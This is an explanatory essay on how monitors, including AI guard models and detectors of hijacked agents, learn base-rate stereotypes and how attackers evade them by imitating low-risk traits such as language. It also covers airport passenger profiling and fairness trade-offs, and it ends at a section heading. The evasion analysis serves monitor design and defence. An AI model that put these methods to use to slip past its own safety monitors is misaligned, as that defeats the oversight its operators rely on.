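# Base-rate stereotypes in AI monitors and how attackers exploit them

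## How a monitor comes to treat a harmless trait as a sign of threat

A monitor is a system that reads messages, code or behaviour and flags what looks harmful. Spam filters and fraud detectors are monitors, and AI companies now run monitors on the traffic of their own products. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, reports that Anthropic screens all traffic with a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute, and passes whatever it flags to a stronger classifier. Some monitors are guard models, which are language models trained to label the requests or answers of another AI system as safe or unsafe.

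Most monitors learn from past cases, where threats are seldom spread evenly and may cluster in one language, dialect or writing style. A monitor that has learned this pattern catches more threats of the familiar kind, but it also flags more harmless people who share the trait and looks less closely at attackers who avoid it. This is a base-rate stereotype, in which the monitor treats a group's record as evidence about each of its members. It can arise without anyone intending it, and it isn't necessarily a statistical mistake, because a group's record is often informative.

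### Thresholds and error rates

A monitor usually gives each case a score and flags every case above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases it does not flag. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

*Iris Content Guard* (2026) measures how many harmful requests each model catches at the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of safe items. The paper's own guard model catches 78.6%. A DeepSeek model with almost the same F1 score, a common summary of accuracy (88.5% against 88.8%), catches only 46.6%. The 5% limit is generous, since *Exstill* reports that Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic.

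Researchers often report a monitor's AUC instead, which does not depend on any threshold. AUC is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is easy to misread because it stays the same when threats become rarer. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) studies tools that predict violence by US defendants awaiting trial. It calculates that with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of flags are right if half of the defendants go on to offend, but only about 10% are right if 3% do.

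The same arithmetic applies to monitors of AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUC of 0.879, at a threshold that catches 80% of attacks. When 2% of cases are attacks, the detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% of cases are attacks, only one alert in 250 is real. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. The overall false positive rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of harmless cases, and it can hide a group that is flagged much more often than average.

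### The prior as a hidden threshold

The base rate is the share of cases in a group that are real threats. The prior is the probability of threat that a monitor assigns before it weighs the content. A monitor with good records would set its prior for each group to that group's base rate, then update on what it reads.

Bayes' rule describes the update. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1% becomes 1 to 99:

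posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds of a threat after reading the content. The likelihood ratio is how much more often such content appears among threats than among harmless cases. To bring the odds to even, the ratio must be 99 if the prior is 1%, and about 32 if it is 3%. According to Pollanen, current violence-prediction tools achieve a ratio of roughly 2 to 6. Some analysts conclude from a high ratio alone that a flagged person is probably guilty. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) identifies this error as the prosecutor's fallacy, because it ignores the prior odds, which can be low enough to outweigh any fixed ratio.

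Now suppose that the monitor flags a case once the probability of threat reaches some level. Turning the equation around gives the evidence it requires:

required likelihood ratio = required posterior odds ÷ prior odds

If one group has ten times the prior odds of another, the monitor needs only a tenth as much evidence to flag a member of the first group. A different prior therefore acts as a different threshold on the content score. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that a single threshold on the posterior typically means different thresholds on the signal for different groups, and vice versa. Much argument about fairness starts here, because people who apply the same standard of probability to everyone and people who apply the same standard of evidence can both honestly claim to treat people alike.

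### Two languages, worked through

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 messages, 90,000 are in language A, where 0.1% are attacks, and 10,000 are in language B, where 1% are. That makes 90 attacks in A and 100 in B. A monitor computes a content score for each message. In both languages, the scores are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless messages and 3 for attacks. The monitor separates attacks from harmless messages well, with an AUC of about 0.98 within each language. It flags a message when the probability of attack reaches 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

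Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a score s as exp(3s − 4.5). In A the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the required ratio is 999 ÷ 9 = 111, which corresponds to a score of about 3.07. In B the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the required ratio is 11 and a score of about 2.30 is enough. The remaining figures come from tables of the normal distribution.

| | Language A | Language B |
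| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless messages | 89,910 | 9,900 |
| Attacks | 90 | 100 |
| Threshold on the content score | 3.07 | 2.30 |
| Miss rate | 53% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 0.11% | 1.07% |
| Attacks caught | 42 | 76 |
| False alarms | 96 | 106 |

The monitor catches about 118 of the 190 attacks and raises roughly 203 false alarms (the entries in the table are rounded). A harmless writer in B is ten times as likely to trigger a false alarm as a harmless writer in A, and B accounts for more than half of the false alarms though it carries only a tenth of the traffic. This example assumes that the content score is unbiased between the two languages. But a message that scores 2.7 has a 3.5% chance of being an attack if it is in A and a 27% chance if it is in B, so the monitor flags it only in B.

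The distance between the two thresholds is the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' prior odds, divided by the distance between the two bell curves. Here that is ln(10.1) ÷ 3, or 0.77. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) gives the underlying formula for a monitor that minimizes errors. If the curves are centred on −μ and μ, each with variance σ², and the base rate is π, the best threshold is (σ² ÷ 2μ) × ln((1 − π) ÷ π). The 10% rule shifts this threshold by the same amount for both languages. Group membership affects the threshold more when the content score is less informative. If the curves were 1.5 apart instead of 3, the gap between A and B would double to 1.54.

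### How a classifier picks up a prior that nobody wrote down

A classifier can learn this bias from ordinary training, without an engineer entering the 0.1% and 1% rates. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to make its average error on labelled examples as low as possible. Any trait that correlates with the label helps lower that error, and a text's language is always detectable. In the two-language example, suppose the classifier adds up evidence in log-odds, with one weight for the content score and another for being in language B. Its error is lowest when the weight on content is 3 per point and the weight on B is 2.31, which is the logarithm of 10.1 again. Writing in B then counts the same as an extra 0.77 points on the content score.

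A spurious cue is a trait that correlates with threats in the data but does not make anything a threat. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes both conditions when it describes keywords and formatting that accompany harmful requests in safety training data without determining harm. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a spurious correlation only by whether the label is more or less common among cases with the attribute than it is overall. That definition is too broad for monitors because it would also count an explicit threat as a spurious cue.

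A correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this by editing texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, then checking whether the prediction changed. In a collection of sentence pairs, one pattern of words raised the odds of the "contradiction" label tenfold, yet neither of the two classifiers they tried relied on it. In a large set of online comments, they found ten patterns associated with the toxicity label, six of them containing words for demographic identities. Both classifiers relied on all ten, at least when the edits removed patterns that occurred together. One method for suppressing such cues, applied to their patterns, raised one classifier's accuracy in its worst group from 59% to 66%. The same method applied to a simpler list, made up entirely of insults, reached 69%. Compared with that version, the one built on their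 patterns was more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned any of eight identities but less accurate on toxic comments that mentioned them. They attributed the difference to heavier suppression of the link between identity and toxicity.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, give the usual explanation for why a model learns the cue even when the content is available. The cue lets the model classify most examples correctly and confidently. Once the error on those examples levels off, further training does little to teach the model the real features, and it memorises the exceptions instead. One of their tests used a classifier for blond hair, with a collection of celebrity photographs that included very few blond men. The classifier was right 92.4% of the time overall but only 50.5% of the time in its worst group.

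LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a version of this for a small two-layer network. The correct label depends on a combination of two inputs, while a third input, the cue, agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns the cue first, exponentially fast, and this holds back its learning of the combination. Given enough data to learn the combination if the cue were absent, its accuracy tends to 100% where the cue agrees with the label and to 0% where it does not. The proof requires a nearly perfect cue, with the share of exceptions shrinking as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share of exceptions, the paper has only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule without forgetting the cue. The theorem is therefore probably a poor guide to a cue as weak as language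 B, where 99% of messages are harmless and the cue biases the monitor's judgement of content without replacing it.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) give the best measurements of this effect in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. In one experiment, they inserted meaningless marker words into book reviews and trained a classifier to predict whether readers found each review helpful. The marker agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and never in the final test. Ordinary training reached 81.4% accuracy when the marker's link to the label held and 11.7% when it reversed. Invariant risk minimisation, which penalises any feature whose link to the label varies between training sets, scored 75.8% and 67.2%. Across nine set-ups, this method was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training when the link held and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate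 when it reversed.

Two further results from the same experiments matter for monitors. When Grunenwald and colleagues added noise to the labels, so that content predicted them less well, ordinary training leaned harder on the marker, much as the threshold formula would suggest. They saw something similar with real biographies, where the task was to tell two professions apart and gender was the misleading cue: with gender reversed, ordinary training got 28.3% right for the most similar pairs of professions and 58.4% for the most distant. The remedy also has a condition attached. If the cue is equally strong in every training set, invariant risk minimisation has nothing to work with and falls back to ordinary training. A developer whose entire record shows language B as the riskier one, to the same degree throughout, is in that position. (The markers were artificial, and the team trained only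 the last layer of the classifier, so the exact sizes may not carry over to a modern guard model.)

### When attackers switch

In those experiments, the researchers reversed the cue. Attackers can reverse it themselves against a real monitor through imitation, which means adopting a trait that the monitor associates with low risk. In the example, they would write in A.

If all 100 attackers in B switch to A and change nothing else, all 190 attacks face the threshold of 3.07, and the monitor catches about 90 of them, down from 118. Harmless writers in B still set off 106 false alarms, although B no longer contains any attacks. A monitor that ignores language and applies a single threshold of 2.87 to everyone produces the same total number of false alarms, about 203, and catches about 105 attacks whether or not attackers switch. Using the prior therefore catches about 14 more attacks than the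 single threshold if no attackers switch, and about 15 fewer if they all do. The two monitors catch the same number when 48 of the 100 have switched.

Retraining on the new record does not solve the problem. The base rate rises to 0.21% in A and falls to zero in B, so a monitor that strictly applied Bayes' rule would let through anything written in B. A sensible developer would keep the prior for B above zero, but attackers would still find it easier to evade the monitor in B and could switch back.

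Attackers have reason to imitate traits they can change without weakening the attack. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, illustrate the distinction with a bank. An applicant's income may affect whether they repay a loan, while their education may only correlate with repayment because both reflect social background. An applicant who raises their income improves the real outcome, but one who alters a spurious feature changes only the prediction, which the paper treats as gaming. This kind of change suits an attacker because the message remains just as harmful, whereas altering the harmful content would mean giving up part of the attack.

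In that model people go to no more trouble than a favourable decision is worth to them, and the paper adds that malicious or highly motivated people will go further than past data would suggest. How long a prior stays useful therefore depends on how hard it is to switch. Changing language is easy for someone who can translate a message. Adopting another dialect or claiming another job title may be easier still, and the same worry applies to profiling air passengers. Jung and colleagues note that a single threshold on the probability of guilt is the accurate choice only as long as behaviour is fixed. Once people respond to the rule, the best choice can, under certain conditions, be equal error rates, a fairness standard that gives every group the same false positive rate and the same miss rate. The common threshold of 2.87 meets that standard, with a false positive rate of 0.20% and a miss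 rate of 45% in both languages, but only because the content score works equally well in A and B, which is a large assumption for real languages.

### Real base rates and recorded ones

The 0.1% and 1% used so far were true rates, but a monitor learns only from recorded rates, which also depend on who did the looking. Criminologists face the same problem with arrest data. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) explains that racial differences in rearrest can come from differences in involvement in crime or in law enforcement. It adds that the limited evidence available does not point to enforcement as a major factor in arrests for violent crime. The cause may therefore differ by offence, and neither is safe to assume.

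Suppose instead that 1% of messages are attacks in both languages, but past reviewers found only one in ten of those in A. The record again shows rates of 0.1% and 1%, so the monitor again sets its thresholds at 3.07 and 2.30. A now contains 900 attacks, and the monitor misses about 475 of them. With the correct prior, it would use 2.30 for A too and miss about 218, while raising some 860 more false alarms, which the 10% rule allows. The flawed record therefore lets through roughly 257 more attacks, without any attacker having to imitate anyone.

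Reviewers can also distort the record by mislabelling cases. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers labellers who wrongly mark good cases from a disadvantaged group as bad, and samples that leave out too many of the group's good cases. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on such data overestimates how often the group's cases are bad, and the paper examines whether a fairness constraint can make it more accurate. In the original example, by contrast, equal treatment meant catching 14 fewer attacks as long as attackers did not change their behaviour.

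Uneven enforcement can distort a model's inputs as well as its labels. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the hypothetical example of a black and a white defendant who have made the same number of drug sales and pose a similar risk. If the police arrest black sellers more often, the black defendant has the longer record. As long as the outcomes are recorded correctly, a model that is given the defendant's race can easily correct for this by learning to give past drug arrests less weight for black defendants. Withholding race would prevent that correction, so hiding a trait from a model is not always the fair option. If the outcomes are biased too, the model has no reliable data from which to learn the correction.

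Pollanen quantifies the same effect with a deliberately simple model. Two groups have the same 3% base rate, and a tool flags anyone with enough of ten recorded risk markers. Each marker is recorded for 15% of harmless people in the first group and 35% in the second, which is more heavily policed. The tool catches 62.4% of real cases in both groups, but its false positive rate is 1.1% in the first and 14.8% in the second. As a result, 64% of flags are correct in the first group and only 11% in the second. The model shows that groups with equal base rates can still have unequal false positive rates.

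Errors in the record can also reinforce themselves. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who visits one of two areas each day, with odds set by the crimes recorded so far, and who records crime only in the area he visits. If the true rates are equal, the system's estimate still settles on a random split between the areas, and the odds of each split depend only on the starting counts. With one recorded crime in each area at the start, every split is equally likely. If the true rates are 10% and 11%, all the visits end up going to the second area. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the effect but does not remove it. But in a recent simulation of Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), the commercial system PredPol was generally the fairest of three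 models, although its bias between neighbourhoods grew the fastest in most scenarios.

A message monitor can fall into the same loop whenever its own flags decide which messages people review and those reviews become its next training set. In the policing model, sending the officer to an area at random breaks the loop. For a monitor, the equivalent is to have people review a random sample of messages from each language, regardless of score. This removes the bias in which messages get reviewed, but not any bias in how reviewers label them. It is also slow. If 0.1% of messages are attacks, reviewers would have to read 10,000 messages to find about ten.

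## Airport passenger profiling in the United States

The attackers in the two-language example knew which language the monitor trusted. In the late 1990s, US airports began using a profile to choose passengers for extra checks. The government kept the profile secret, which should have made imitation harder. A 2002 paper for an MIT course argued that the secrecy hardly mattered, because passengers could tell whether the system had flagged them. Later authors disagreed with that paper, and with each other, about how attackers behave and what the searches are for.

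### A secret profile with visible results

The system was called Computer Assisted Passenger Screening, or CAPS (CAPPS in later papers). In February 1997, a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore had recommended automated profiling to separate a large majority of low-risk passengers from a few who deserved more attention. The commission wanted the Justice Department to check that selection was not based on race, religion, national origin or sex, and wanted the system to pick some passengers at random to avoid singling out any one group.

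Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, describe how CAPS worked, based on news reports, interviews with airport staff, congressional records and prototypes by companies bidding to build later versions. In their account, software searched the record of past plots for patterns in ticket purchases and combined them into a profile. Paying cash for a one-way ticket might raise a passenger's score, but it is a spurious cue because it doesn't make anyone dangerous. At check-in, the software compared each passenger with the profile and flagged the 3% to 8% with the highest scores on the flight, plus a few more at random. Martonosi (2005), in *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, gives a higher figure of about 15% for the share flagged.

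Until September 2001 a flag affected only a passenger's checked bags. Afterwards it could mean a search of hand luggage, questioning, a body search or an escort to the gate, all of which a passenger notices. A group planning an attack could therefore send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing suspicious, and see which of them the profile missed. It would not need to learn what was in the profile. (Chakrabarti and Strauss's example of a passenger who realised that he was being singled out, the Microsoft executive Charles Simonyi, comes from an article of May 1997. By their own account the first version of CAPS was finished only in 1998, so he may have met some earlier procedure.)

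To work out what this costs, they suppose that a thorough search stops 75% of armed attackers and ordinary screening stops 25%. They chose both figures arbitrarily. The airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks all of them at random, it stops

0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29% of attackers.

If it uses the profile for 6% and picks only 2% at random, then against an attacker who is certain to escape the profile it stops

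0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26%.

Each extra percentage point in the chance of a thorough search adds half a point to the chance of stopping the attacker, so profiling breaks even when it flags only 6% of the attackers who turn up armed. On these numbers, a moderately effective profile that flagged half of them would raise the chance of stopping an attacker to 51%, which is 22 points better than random selection. A profile that attackers could evade completely would do three points worse than random selection. The loss would be larger if Martonosi's 15% is right, because random selection would then stop 32.5% of attackers, while a completely evaded profile with 2% random checks would still stop only 26%.

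In this reconstruction, whether a passenger is flagged depends on who else is on the flight, so a few trial trips cannot guarantee that an attacker will escape the profile. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of score distribution and number of trial trips. Every trial flight had 75 other passengers, and scores followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 20. In one version, representing a moderately good profile, attackers averaged 50 points and everyone else 30. In another, representing a very good profile, the averages were 70 and 20. The quality of the profile made little difference to the results. Profiling did worse than random selection once the attacker had made about four unflagged trips, and the scores were useless after six.

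That last finding is less damaging than it sounds, because the simulation counts the unflagged trips of the member who gets through but not how many others the group had to try first. With those bell curves, the moderate profile would flag roughly 29% of the group's members on a first trip, and the very good one roughly 83%. Against the very good profile, a group would have to try about six people on average to find one with a single unflagged trip, and a small group may not have such a person.

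Martonosi thinks passengers more likely keep the same risk status from flight to flight, as a National Research Council committee had described. If so, a member of an attacking group who flies once without being flagged would know that the profile rates them low-risk. Random checks do little to hide this, because they can make a low-risk member look high-risk but never the reverse. They are useful mainly on the day of the attack, when they are the only thorough search a low-risk member might face.

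### When a trial run discourages an attack

Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that the group will attack regardless of what it learns. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, drop that assumption. In their model, a group has a deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of success at which it will go ahead, and a trial run can deter the group by lowering its estimate of success below that threshold.

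Their example has a lone attacker who needs at least a 25% chance. Ordinary screening stops 20% of attempts and thorough screening 85%. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging this attacker, and there are no random checks. Without a trial run, the chance of success is

0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 41%,

so the attack goes ahead. With a trial run, there is a 60% chance that the attacker gets the thorough search, realises that an attempt would succeed only 15% of the time, and gives up. Otherwise the attacker goes ahead with an 80% chance. The overall probability of a successful attack is then 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%.

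The example depends on the threshold that Martonosi and Barnett chose. An attacker who would accept a 10% chance of success goes ahead whatever the trial run shows, so the probability of a successful attack stays at 41%. An attacker who required a 50% chance would not attack without a trial run. If a trial run had no downside, this attacker would do one, and the probability of a successful attack would rise from zero to 32%.

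The 32% figure also assumes a single attacker. If the profile flags each member of a group independently, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one member of a pair, and the probability of a successful attack rises to 51%. For a group of five, that probability is 74%. Martonosi and Barnett doubt the independence assumption because it implies that the intelligence services cannot see connections between dangerous people. In her thesis, Martonosi works out the opposite extreme, where flagging one member means flagging them all. A group of any size then learns no more than a single person would, and the probability of a successful attack returns to 32%. The system's ability to link people therefore matters as much as the quality of the profile. By the same logic, a message monitor is vulnerable if one person can open many accounts that it cannot link.

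### Better screening for everyone

Martonosi and Barnett get more practical use out of a simpler piece of algebra. If random checks are rare, the chance of stopping an attacker who tries to board is roughly

Q = p + C × e,

where p is the share of attackers that ordinary screening stops, C is the chance that the profile flags an attacker, and e is how much a thorough search adds to p. An improvement in p counts in full because everybody goes through ordinary screening. An improvement in C is multiplied by e, and an improvement in e by C, and both of these are below 1. If thorough searches are no better than ordinary ones, e is zero and even a perfect profile is worthless. Something like this happened on September 11, 2001, when several of the hijackers received extra scrutiny and all of them boarded. The procedures did not look for box cutters, let alone forbid them.

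They guess that p = 20%, C = 50% and e = 30%, which gives Q = 35%. Raising Q to 40% would take five more percentage points of p or, through the profile alone, about 17 more points of C. To account for deterrence, they assume that the lowest chance of success attackers will accept is equally likely to lie anywhere between 25% and 75%. At Q = 35%, an attempt has a 65% chance of success, which meets 80% of possible thresholds, so the probability of a successful attack is 0.80 × 0.65, or 52%. At Q = 40%, the probability is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%, so a five-point increase in Q lowers the risk by ten points.

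They call these inputs "mildly educated" guesses at best and decline to make recommendations from them. Raising p by a point may also cost far more than raising C by a point, because it requires new equipment or procedures for every passenger, and the algebra leaves out cost. But the two sides agree on this point. When Chakrabarti and Strauss raise the success rate of ordinary screening from 25% to 40%, the share of attackers stopped by the random system rises from 29% to 42.8%, a bigger change than any their profile produces once attackers have beaten it. *Passenger Profiling, Imperfect Screening, and Airport Security*, an economic model of airport searches, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, better detection always reduces crime, while better targeting reduces it in the targeted group but not necessarily overall.

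The real cases that Chakrabarti and Strauss offer in support are weaker. One is Ahmed Ressam, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport and was caught in December 1999 after taking a ferry from Canada with explosives in his car. His false papers had passed a background check, but a customs officer, Diana Dean, had him searched because he seemed nervous. This shows the limits of a profile built on records, but Dean was also choosing whom to search thoroughly, based on behaviour. Their other case is the Israeli airline El Al, which questions every passenger closely but combines the answers with information it already holds about them.

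### Square-root sampling

Even an airport with good estimates of risk must decide how to divide searches among people. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, asks how to find one culprit in a large population with as few checks as possible. Each person i has a known probability pᵢ of being the culprit. Each check selects one person at random, choosing person i with probability qᵢ, and nobody records who has already passed.

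If the culprit is person i, the number of checks until the culprit comes up averages 1/qᵢ. Averaging over everyone who might be the culprit gives

expected checks = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ.

The q's must add up to 1, so checking one person more often means checking someone else less. Moving a small amount of probability to person i reduces the sum at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ², and taking it from person j increases the sum at a rate of pⱼ/qⱼ². At the minimum no such move helps, so p/q² must be the same for everyone. That makes q proportional to the square root of p, so someone nine times as likely to be the culprit should be checked three times as often. The minimum value of the sum is (Σ √pᵢ)².

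Press defines strong profiling as checking people at least in proportion to their risk. If checks are exactly proportional to risk (qᵢ = pᵢ), every term in the sum is 1, so the search takes as many checks on average as there are people, the same as with uniform random checks.

Suppose one of 1,000 people is the culprit, and 100 of them are each nine times as likely to be the culprit as any of the other 900. Each of the 100 then has a 0.5% chance of being the culprit, so there is a 50% chance that the culprit is among them.

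| | Uniform checks | Square-root checks | Proportional checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of checks that fall on the 100 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Average checks if the culprit is one of the 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Average checks if the culprit is one of the 900 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Average checks overall | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Average checks if all 1,000 are in fact equally risky | 1,000 | 1,120 | 1,640 |

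Proportional checks find a culprit among the 100 quickly, but they recheck the innocent members of that group so often that the advantage disappears. By the time the search ends, an innocent person in the group has been checked about five times, compared with two under the square-root rule and one under uniform checks.

Most of the inefficiency comes from not remembering who has already been checked. If the airport could check each person on a list once, riskiest first, it would need about 300 checks on average. Even with the list in random order, it would need about 500, fewer than with the best rule without memory. Press calls such a list "authoritarian" and suggests that a government might rule it out for moral or practical reasons.

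The square-root rule assumes that there is exactly one culprit, that the airport knows every probability without error, and that the probabilities never change. In *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) set out these strong assumptions more carefully than Press does. They also point out that the rule fixes how often the airport checks a person in total, so someone who flies twice as often should face half the chance of a search on each trip.

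If the priors are wrong and everyone is equally risky, square-root checks take 12% longer than uniform ones, and proportional checks take 64% longer (bottom row of the table). A culprit who adapts and can always pass for one of the 900 does more harm, and uniform checks are then the best of the three rules (third row). Press rules this out by assuming that the culprit's probability of being in each position is given in advance and does not depend on the checks.

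In Scientific American's *Face Value*, Press says that the square-root rule limits profiling so much that it may no longer be worth its social cost, and that in his view it isn't. A year later, in UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010), he recommends uniform random checks instead, because they deter attackers, are easy to run and do not depend on assumptions that may be false. He adds that the results of profiling can seem to justify it, through the same feedback loop as in predictive policing. For example, police who breathalyse people called Patrick more often than others will catch more drunk drivers called Patrick.

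### Stopping one flight

In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, Meng (2012) argues that an airport should minimise the probability that an armed attacker gets through security on a single pass, rather than the expected time to detection. Someone who boards with a bomb will not come back through security for another chance of being searched, and a passenger who carries nothing dangerous is little threat to that flight, whatever they may be planning.

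That changes the answer completely. In his example there are 880 people, and the airport can search 220 of them. Forty have a 1% chance each of being the attacker, 200 have a 0.25% chance, and the remaining 640 share the last 10%. If the airport searches the 220 riskiest people, the attacker escapes a search 15% of the time. Under the square-root rule, which searches all of the 40, half of the 200 and an eighth of the 640, the figure is 33.75%. Under uniform checks it is 75%. (Meng also corrects the formula in Press's follow-up article, which could assign someone a probability of search above 1.)

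The case for uniform checks is stronger if the same person passes through many times and one search is enough to catch them. As the number of passes grows, the rule that minimises the chance of escape gets closer to uniform. In Meng's example, uniform checks do better than the square-root rule from about the fifteenth pass, because that rule searches the 640 so rarely. Uniform checks never match the best rule, whose chance of escape stays below a third of theirs, but they need no information about anybody. This suggests that uniform checks suit a monitor better against a slow fraud, which it has many chances to catch because the fraud runs through many messages, than against a single message that does its damage on arrival.

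### Attackers who game the profile

In *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues (2013) let attackers change their attributes and behaviour to fool the profile, and let the airport set up its checks with that in mind. Press's model leaves out the attacker's adaptation, and Chakrabarti and Strauss's leaves out the airport's. Cavusoglu and colleagues compare screening without profiling to two ways of profiling. Without profiling, everyone goes through a screening device and staff inspect whoever sets it off. In the first way of profiling, staff inspect everyone the profile flags, and only the rest go through the device. In the second, everyone goes through a device, but the airport sets it differently for flagged and unflagged passengers, much as the monitor in the two-language example had one threshold for A and another for B.

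They find that either kind of profiling, set up optimally, does at least as well as no profiling on the total expected cost of security, the share of harmless passengers whom staff inspect and the share of attackers detected. This is true even when attackers can game the profile, and the benefit grows as the profile becomes harder to game.

This contradicts Chakrabarti and Strauss less than it seems to, because they fix the split at 6% by profile and 2% at random. An airport that expected attackers to beat its profile could move all 8% to random checks and return to the 29% detection rate. An optimal design can always give a poor profile very little weight, and this is probably a large part of why profiling does no worse than random screening in the later model. The result is less reassuring if an agency overrates its profile or keeps the same settings for years while attackers learn.

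Even without overconfidence, whether profiling helps depends on how the checks are arranged. Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan (2010), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security*, study the arrangement the government used with CAPS, in which staff search everyone the profile flags and a device screens the rest. This arrangement is better than having no profile only if the profile is good enough relative to the device. If the device is very good, adding the profile can at the same time raise costs, catch fewer attackers, make the device's alarms less reliable and inconvenience more harmless passengers. If flagged and unflagged passengers instead go through separately tuned devices, profiling still improves overall welfare and spares harmless passengers some inconvenience.

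The main remaining dispute is how many attackers can pass as low-risk. Meng mentions that attackers may game any rule that treats people differently, but does not model this. His example can be extended to include it. If every attacker looks like one of the 640, searching the 220 riskiest people misses all of them, the square-root rule misses 87.5%, and uniform checks miss 75%. If only some attackers switch and the others remain distributed as before, searching the riskiest people is the best of the three rules until 60% have switched. The square-root rule is best from there to about 77%, and uniform checks are best beyond that.

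Random checks are therefore a limited defence. Attackers cannot learn to avoid them by studying the system, but the checks catch only a small share of attackers unless the airport can search a large share of passengers. Keeping some random checks alongside a profile gives the airport some protection if the profile fails, and how many it should keep depends on how often that happens.

There is little public evidence on how often profiling flags attackers. Martonosi estimates that the system in use in 2005 would flag 96% of them and that its planned successor, Secure Flight, would flag 90%. Both estimates rest on a figure in another paper, whose authors had seen the classified value and altered it for publication. On September 11, the earlier system flagged six of the 19 hijackers, or 32%. Martonosi and Barnett suspect that even this may be artificially high, because the hijackers had made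 trial runs and knew that the extra screening at the time didn't threaten their plan, so they had little reason to avoid it. But they add that profiling may have improved since then, and they use 50% in their numerical case as a first guess for the foreseeable future.

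## When equal error rates across groups are also the safest rule

Uniform airport checks work best against attackers who can always pass as low-risk, and they also treat every passenger alike. For a monitor that scores cases, equal treatment can be defined in several ways, and researchers have proved that the main definitions conflict. Two separate security arguments nevertheless favor one of them, equal error rates.

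### Why the definitions conflict

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with an equation that holds for any tool that flags people:

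false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the group's base rate and v is the share of flags that are correct. In the COMPAS data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which gives odds of 1.04 and 0.64. If v and the miss rate are the same for both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants has to be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed fewer reoffenders among black defendants, which widened the gap.

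Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 10% of the people with a score of 10% go on to offend, and so on for every other score. The average score in a group then equals its base rate. If x is the average score of those who offend and y the average score of those who don't, then

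p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, so y = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − x).

If a score is calibrated for two groups with different base rates, either the innocent or the guilty in one group must have a higher average score than their counterparts in the other, unless the score predicts perfectly by giving every guilty case a 1 and every innocent case a 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to meeting all three conditions (calibration, equal average scores for the guilty, and equal average scores for the innocent) requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

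In the original two-language example, the common threshold of 2.87 gives both languages the same error rates. About 21% of flagged messages in language A are attacks, compared with 73% in language B. The monitor flags some messages in A that have only a 6% chance of being attacks, while letting through messages in B that have up to a 38% chance of being attacks.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* objects to this kind of trade. If behaviour is fixed and each type of error does the same harm whoever it affects, the best policy is to flag a case whenever its probability of threat exceeds the harm of a flag divided by the benefit of stopping a threat. The 10% rule in the example is right if the benefit of stopping an attack is ten times the harm of a flag. The paper adds that such a rule can be best for each community separately, because much of the harm from violent crime falls on the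 offender's own community. That defence is weaker for a message monitor, because harmless writers in B suffer all of B's false alarms, while an attack written in B may hurt anyone.

### When people respond to the rule

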